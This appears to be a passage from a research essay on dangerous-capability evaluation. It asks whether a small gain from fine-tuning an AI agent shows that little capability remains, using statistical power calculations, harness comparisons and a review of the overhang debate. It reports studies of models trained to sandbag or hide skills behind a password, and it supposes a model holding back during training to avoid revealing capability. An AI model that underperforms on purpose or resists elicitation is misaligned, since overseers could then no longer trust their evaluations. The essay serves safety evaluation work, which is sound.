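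The difference from trip planning makes sense because the accepted edits there changed what the agent did, and a model can learn to do those things without the harness. Training on successful attempts cannot give a model the contents of a page it can no longer see. It could at most teach the model to take better notes. The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses also differ in what the model can see, since the Provider Adapter restored information that the Standard harness had removed. An outsider who fine-tuned a model in a harness with poor memory might find little gain and wrongly conclude that the model was near its limit.

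### How the baseline harness changes the residual gain

The gain still available in an already trained agent can come from improving either the harness or the model, and whichever is improved first can appear to account for most of it. For Qwen3.5-9B, improving the harness first appears to add 0.119, and tuning the model afterward 0.007. In the opposite order, tuning appears to add 0.131 and the harness −0.005. For the 4B model, each method added between 0.08 and 0.14 in either order.

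A weak baseline harness usually inflates the gain from fine-tuning because some of the training goes into making up for the harness. The choice of baseline mattered in the same way in METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 and for Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual. A harness that matches the developer's training shrinks the gain because the model can already use it well and scores high without tuning. Part of that decline is real, because the model performs better before tuning. But a small gain doesn't show that the model has learned all it could, particularly when the score is close to 100%, as with Astra.

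The harness does not always matter this much. Fang and colleagues' training raised their coding model's score by about as many points in a weak harness as in a much better one, so it apparently fixed a problem that neither harness had fixed.

To avoid crediting training with gains that a better harness would have provided, an evaluator can compare the tuned model's best score in any harness with the untuned model's best score in any harness. On the held-out tasks, that difference is 0.082 for the 4B model and 0.012 for the 9B model. The evaluator also has to test the harness on tasks its builders did not use, because a harness can do well on some tasks and fail on others. The hand-made harness, for example, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The comparison may still understate what training can do, because Tian and colleagues developed each improved harness around the untuned model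 and did not repeat the procedure for the tuned one.

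## What a small gain shows about the capability that remains

Several conditions must hold before a small gain from fine-tuning shows that an agent has little latent capability left. The test must have room for a higher score, and the evaluator must run enough tasks to detect one. The training tasks must cover the skill in question, and the budget must match what the actor of concern could spend. The evaluator also needs evidence that the method can bring out a skill the model is known to have. If any of these conditions fails, a model with a lot left to gain can show the same small gain as a model with almost nothing left.

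### Room to rise, relevant tasks and a realistic budget

An evaluator can check whether a test leaves room for improvement by running a stronger model or a skilled person on the same tasks. If the stronger model reaches 85% and the tuned one stops at 64%, at least 85% of the tasks are solvable and the scorer accepts correct work on them. If no stronger model is available, the evaluator has to read the failed attempts and judge whether the model or the scorer was wrong. The room for improvement also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra had 37 points left to gain in one ARC-AGI-3 harness and 0.1 in the other.

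A test can also be too hard to show progress, as the simulated networks in the gpt-oss study may have been. If training doubled an agent's chance of completing a long hacking operation from 0.5% to 1% per attempt, the trained agent would still have about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of failing 30 attempts in a row.

The results of fine-tuning a model on software repairs are weak evidence of whether it could learn to find security flaws. General agent habits do carry over between fields, as they did when Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. But a developer's own agent training has probably taught those habits already, so outside training on tasks from a different field adds less.

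Budgets for outside training have ranged from $169 for Jesson's command-line run on o4-mini to perhaps $24 million for Composer 2. A small gain from a run near the bottom of that range is little evidence of how much a criminal group or a state could gain with a model's weights and millions of dollars to spend.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small gain

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 agent tasks as released and 64 after fine-tuning. Each score is an estimate of how often the model would solve tasks of this kind. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 points for the first score and 4.8 for the second. The standard error of the difference, calculated as for METR's GPT-4 results, is 6.9 points. The 95% interval for the gain extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 4 points, from about −9 to +17. The data are therefore compatible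 with fine-tuning having made the model worse or having removed more than 40% of its failures.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real gain of a given size. If the true gain is 5 points, a test with 100 tasks has only about an 11% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of tasks an evaluator needs. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, and with one attempt per task, the unpaired version is

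n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after tuning and δ is the gain to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 60% to 65%, n is 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or nearly 1,500 tasks for each version of the model.

This calculation assumes that the two scores come from separate sets of tasks. Evaluators usually run both versions on the same tasks, so they can compare results task by task. Suppose both versions solve 50 of the 100 tasks, neither solves 26, the tuned version alone solves 14 and the released version alone solves 10. The gain is still 4 points, but the standard error depends on the 24 tasks where the versions differ. The standard error falls to √((0.24 − 0.04²)/100), or 4.9 points, and the interval narrows to about −6 to +14.

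Pairing helps more when the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the example, the correlation between their results is about 0.5. The table shows roughly how many tasks an evaluator needs for 80% power when the released model scores 60%.

| True gain in points | Tasks per version, unpaired | Tasks, paired with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,130 | 2,060 |
| 5 | 1,470 | 730 |
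| 10 | 350 | 180 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 |

A model and its fine-tuned copy probably agree on more tasks than two unrelated models do, so the saving from pairing their results could be larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. But pairing requires the result for each task, and developers often publish only averages. Agent tests also tend to be small because each attempt can take hours. Tian and colleagues kept 72 trip-planning tasks for their final tests, and SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks.

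Evaluators can partly compensate by running each task several times. In one of Miller's examples, each model answers 198 questions once, and the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, this falls to 7.5 points. Further repetition helps less and less, because it averages out the luck of individual attempts but not the luck of which tasks are in the test.

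Related tasks make a test less precise than the simple formula implies. If ten tasks use the same codebase, a model that misunderstands the codebase may fail all ten, so they count for fewer than ten independent results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. METR's test of GPT-4 used 195 tasks from only 12 families, so the interval of 0 to 16 points around the measured gain may be too narrow for conclusions about other kinds of task.

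Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% below their true size. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

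To claim that a gain is small, an evaluator needs a confidence interval whose upper end lies below the largest gain that would still count as small. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough. The evaluator should choose the limit before seeing the results. If the limit is 5 points and the true gain is 2, an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain requires about 4,100 tasks per version without pairing, or about 2,100 with it. In the 100-task example, a gain of 17 points is still possible, so the evaluator cannot call the gain small.

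The statistics also assume that the training run was typical. A different random seed or sample of training tasks might have produced a model that scores 5 points higher, and testing one trained model on more tasks would not reveal this. Evaluators would have to repeat the training several times, which few can afford.

### Experiments with skills hidden on purpose

Even a precise measurement of a small gain doesn't show whether the method would have found a larger one if it were possible. One way to check is to hide a skill in a model and see whether fine-tuning recovers it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned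 the model without the password and compared the result with its score when it had the password, which was the known ceiling.

The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, SFT often recovered most of the hidden performance from a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the model can learn less from a one-letter answer than from a worked solution.

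The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their ceiling, however many examples they saw. On explaining mistakes in code, even the reference answers left the models well short of their ceiling, which the researchers had raised with a form of RL that worked better than imitating those answers. They concluded that weak demonstrations also limit real evaluations, such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Weak demonstrations would likely also limit an outsider who tunes a strong agent on a weaker agent's trajectories.

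Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several kinds of RL that scored each answer only 1 or 0. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the software selected 64 of the best answers for further training. After 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never reached a correct solution. RL had too few successes to reinforce, as with Raoof and colleagues' Qwen3-8B before any SFT. In such cases, the gain is small because the model's starting success rate is too low, even though the model has the skill.

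In the same experiments, demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and demonstrations of coding could unlock mathematics. But training on a subject the researchers hadn't locked was not very effective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found a similar limit in a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model they had trained to underperform on it, while demonstrations of other tasks did not. Some models with nothing hidden also improved after the same training, so a rise in score doesn't prove that a skill was hidden.

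When a simple condition suppresses a skill that a model already has, training on a few good demonstrations of the right task will usually reveal it. A small gain after such training is therefore good evidence against this kind of hidden skill. Such skills may be harder to reveal in real cases. In a toy experiment, very small models that were password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a skill may be less prominent in an ordinary model than in one trained specifically to show it when given a password.

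Their method covers only what a suitable prompt could bring out of the model, not what better tools or a large training run such as Cursor's could add. Their tasks were also much shorter than most agent work. We therefore still don't know how often a typical round of agent fine-tuning would miss large possible improvements. A model might also hold back during training, for example by avoiding the strategies that training would reinforce, which would make a small gain even weaker evidence that little capability remains.

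### How far a small gain should change the estimate

A small gain can still lower the probability of large headroom without ruling it out. Suppose an evaluator considers large and little headroom equally likely before fine-tuning. If there is little headroom, the evaluator will see a small gain 95% of the time. If there is a lot, fine-tuning might fail to use it and produce only a small gain, with probability m. After a small gain, the probability of large headroom is m / (m + 0.95) by Bayes' rule.

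If fine-tuning misses large headroom 40% of the time, a small gain lowers the probability that large headroom exists from 50% to about 30%. If it misses large headroom only 5% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. The result also depends on the evaluator's initial estimate, as the table shows.

| Chance that fine-tuning misses large headroom | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
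|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 80% | 17% | 46% | 77% |

An evaluator can miss headroom because the training fails to draw it out or because the test fails to detect the gain. If the training succeeds 75% of the time and the test then detects the gain 80% of the time, the evaluator finds the headroom in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of cases and misses it in 40%. To reduce the miss rate to 5%, both probabilities would have to be about 97.5%. If the training method is weak, adding test tasks eventually stops helping much. Even with perfect detection, the miss rate in this example would be 25%, which leaves a 21% chance of large headroom.

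A second fine-tuning attempt gives more evidence about whether capability remains if it could succeed where the first one failed. If the odds are even that an agent has substantial capability left to gain, and each attempt has a 40% chance of missing it, two independent failures lower the probability that it exists to about 15%. But two teams that use the same few hundred tasks and the same training software are likely to miss the same things, so the second failure lowers the probability much less. A team that changes the tasks, the reward and the harness provides better evidence.

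The numbers here are invented, and no one has measured a miss rate for agentic RL on a large modern agent. An evaluator can still state a range and check whether the decision changes within it. In a discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, commenters disagree about something close to the starting probability in this calculation. In another discussion, *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?*, one participant thinks evaluators can forecast probabilistically whether a future method will draw out a dangerous capability, but can't strictly guarantee that none will. The evaluator would estimate a range for the model's future capability and apply stronger precautions if the 95% upper bound crosses a threshold. A small gain from fine-tuning can narrow that range.

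### Has reinforcement learning closed the gap?

In the post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour uses "overhang" to mean capability that a model already has but nobody has yet drawn out. He argues that companies put much more effort into building the next model than into studying existing ones, so danger thresholds based on today's tests may trigger too late.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the password-locking study, replied that the overhang has probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Developers now use RL to elicit much of the capability that is easy to reach. He expects this to work reasonably well on the kinds of tasks developers train on, as long as the model gets about as much compute per task as it did in training. This is a version of the shrinking-gains hypothesis, in which developers now do the elicitation that outsiders used to do.

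Greenblatt accepts that RL may leave much more capability undeveloped on messy tasks, where software cannot easily check the result. To bound this undeveloped capability, he proposes that evaluators measure the model on tasks like those used in RL and conservatively assume that, with better elicitation, it could do as well on messy tasks. For example, if a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour coding tasks with automatic tests but only 30% of four-hour jobs with vague instructions and several people, the evaluator would plan for 70% on both. Greenblatt says it is not trivial to work out exactly how performance transfers from one kind of task to the other.

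The bound can be too low if RL has not drawn out the model's full capability even on the checkable tasks. Command-line work is easy to check, yet Surge AI's training raised Kimi K2.7 Code from 67% to 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An evaluator who had applied Greenblatt's method to the released model would have started about 15 points too low. The bound therefore needs a margin for the residual gain, which is what further training would add on the checkable tasks. Greenblatt might count some of that gain as new learning and not as elicitation, but an evaluator worried about what others could do with the weights has to allow for both.

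Greenblatt also considered spending far more computing on each task, perhaps as much as a human worker would cost. He guessed that this could give a model the abilities of models 6 to 12 months newer, but would be too expensive to be practical. One commenter objected that Greenblatt had only argued that current methods are a reasonable use of computing, which doesn't show that better methods would add little. Greenblatt also thought that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they seem. So even on his view, the overall room for improvement may be shrinking while a lot remains in a field where developers avoid training their models.

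Alfour answered that the overhang has grown in some ways, because companies are investing heavily in scale, and shrunk in others, because people make the easy improvements first. His main point was that it is "consistently under-estimated". He thinks even an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brings large improvements. He also argued that evaluators who trust their own elicitation are assuming they are better at it than engineers will be over the next two, five or ten years. That objection is strongest for published weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them.

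Other commenters disagreed about why agents make mistakes when they run a simulated vending business or use ordinary websites in the AI Village project. One thought the mistakes come largely from poor elicitation, because Anthropic's models make fewer such mistakes in Claude Code. Another replied that using a graphical interface may be harder for models than coding. Fine-tuning on those tasks would help settle this. A large gain would support the first explanation, but a small gain would support the second only if the method was strong enough to elicit what the models can do.

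One commenter also offered evidence for Greenblatt's side, noting that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command-line tool and 74% in a better setup. The commenter was more sympathetic to the idea that post-training still leaves much capability unused, because the rise of reasoning models had shown that earlier post-training had done so. In 2023, a small gain from the fine-tuning methods then available would have been poor evidence of how much RL on reasoning could add.

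Another commenter tentatively argued that current elicitation methods will probably fail for sufficiently advanced systems. The failure could be gradual, so the gap between elicited and actual capability might already be widening without any clear sign. This would be hard to detect with fine-tuning, because the gains would shrink as the methods became less adequate.

### Whom the elicitation stands in for

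Greenblatt's argument concerns how much capability developers have left undeveloped. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when an evaluator can treat a measured score as an upper bound on the harm a model could do. It distinguishes human-bounding elicitation, which estimates what people could achieve by prompting, equipping or fine-tuning the model, from generalisation-bounding elicitation, which estimates what the model itself might do in deployment situations that the evaluation did not include.

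Outside fine-tuning mostly serves the human-bounding purpose. The evaluator's team represents the attackers, and its result is a useful bound on what they could achieve if the team is at least as capable as they are. The example in the post is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. It is not more capable than the whole open-source community. Both the team and lone attackers can use published improvements, so the team can keep up with them, but a single test cannot account for methods that researchers discover later. If the weights remain secure, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to the results.

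A small gain by a weak academic team may be some evidence of what a lone attacker could achieve, but very little evidence of what a state could. OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment came closer to what a well-funded attacker could do, except that its set of security challenges was small.

For the generalisation-bounding purpose, a small gain has to show that the model would not do much better in deployment. The post gives several ordinary reasons why fine-tuning may fall short even if the model does not resist it:

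- Human demonstrations may teach the wrong strategy. In METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that learned to imitate the experts might do worse.
- Good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few to teach a complicated skill.
- Graders may not recognise better work than their own, in which case RL has nothing to reward.
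- A model may learn during a task that lasts weeks, through its memory or context. Developers may be unable to train directly on tasks of that length, so fine-tuning on short ones may not bring this ability out.

Small test sets create another problem. In the post's example, a developer randomly splits 10 dangerous tasks into 5 for training and 5 for testing. If the only task that involves secret cooperation between models is in the test set, practice on the five training tasks may not help the model with it, and the low score would then look like a lack of ability.

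Fine-tuning works better against simple obstacles. Redwood Research, like ARC Evals, expects a little training to remove refusals, because "do not refuse" is an easy rule to learn. If a short round of SFT adds little, an evaluator can be fairly confident that no simple habit was holding the model back on tasks like those in the training set. But that result doesn't show whether longer training could teach the model to plan better or check its work.

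The post also points out that experiments with skills hidden on purpose can show only whether a method recovers performance that researchers have already seen. Researchers can't build such a test for an ability that nobody has found a way to bring out in a model.

### The developer's next release as a later check

Evaluators can wait for a developer's next release to learn more about how often their fine-tuning misses remaining capability. If the developer trained the new version further from the same pretrained base, its improvement shows part of what the earlier version could still have learned. If that improvement is large, an outsider's small gain on the earlier version was not the most that further training could achieve. The comparison must use the same tasks, harness and token budget for both releases.

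The models compared must also share a pretrained base. This rules out comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5 with its predecessor, because each newer model had additional pretraining. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are a cleaner comparison because both started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, although Cursor also changed its continued pretraining between them.

A large later gain is much more informative than a small one. A developer may use its next round of training to make the model cheaper, faster or safer, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the model had little left to learn. But a large gain may depend on a method that did not exist at the time of the evaluation. If the evaluator's forecast covered only the next six months, such a gain may not count against the forecast. It does count if the model is open-weight, because anyone can apply the new method to the old weights.

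An evaluator could test this properly by recording, at each model's release, a 95% upper bound on how well it could perform after further training, then checking how often later versions from the same base exceed that bound. Over 20 models, well-calibrated bounds should fail about once. If the cases were independent, four or more failures would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many would suggest that the evaluator's method underestimates the remaining capability more often than assumed. Developers could run a faster and cleaner test by giving an outside team an early checkpoint and a fixed budget, continuing their own training from that checkpoint, and comparing the two gains.
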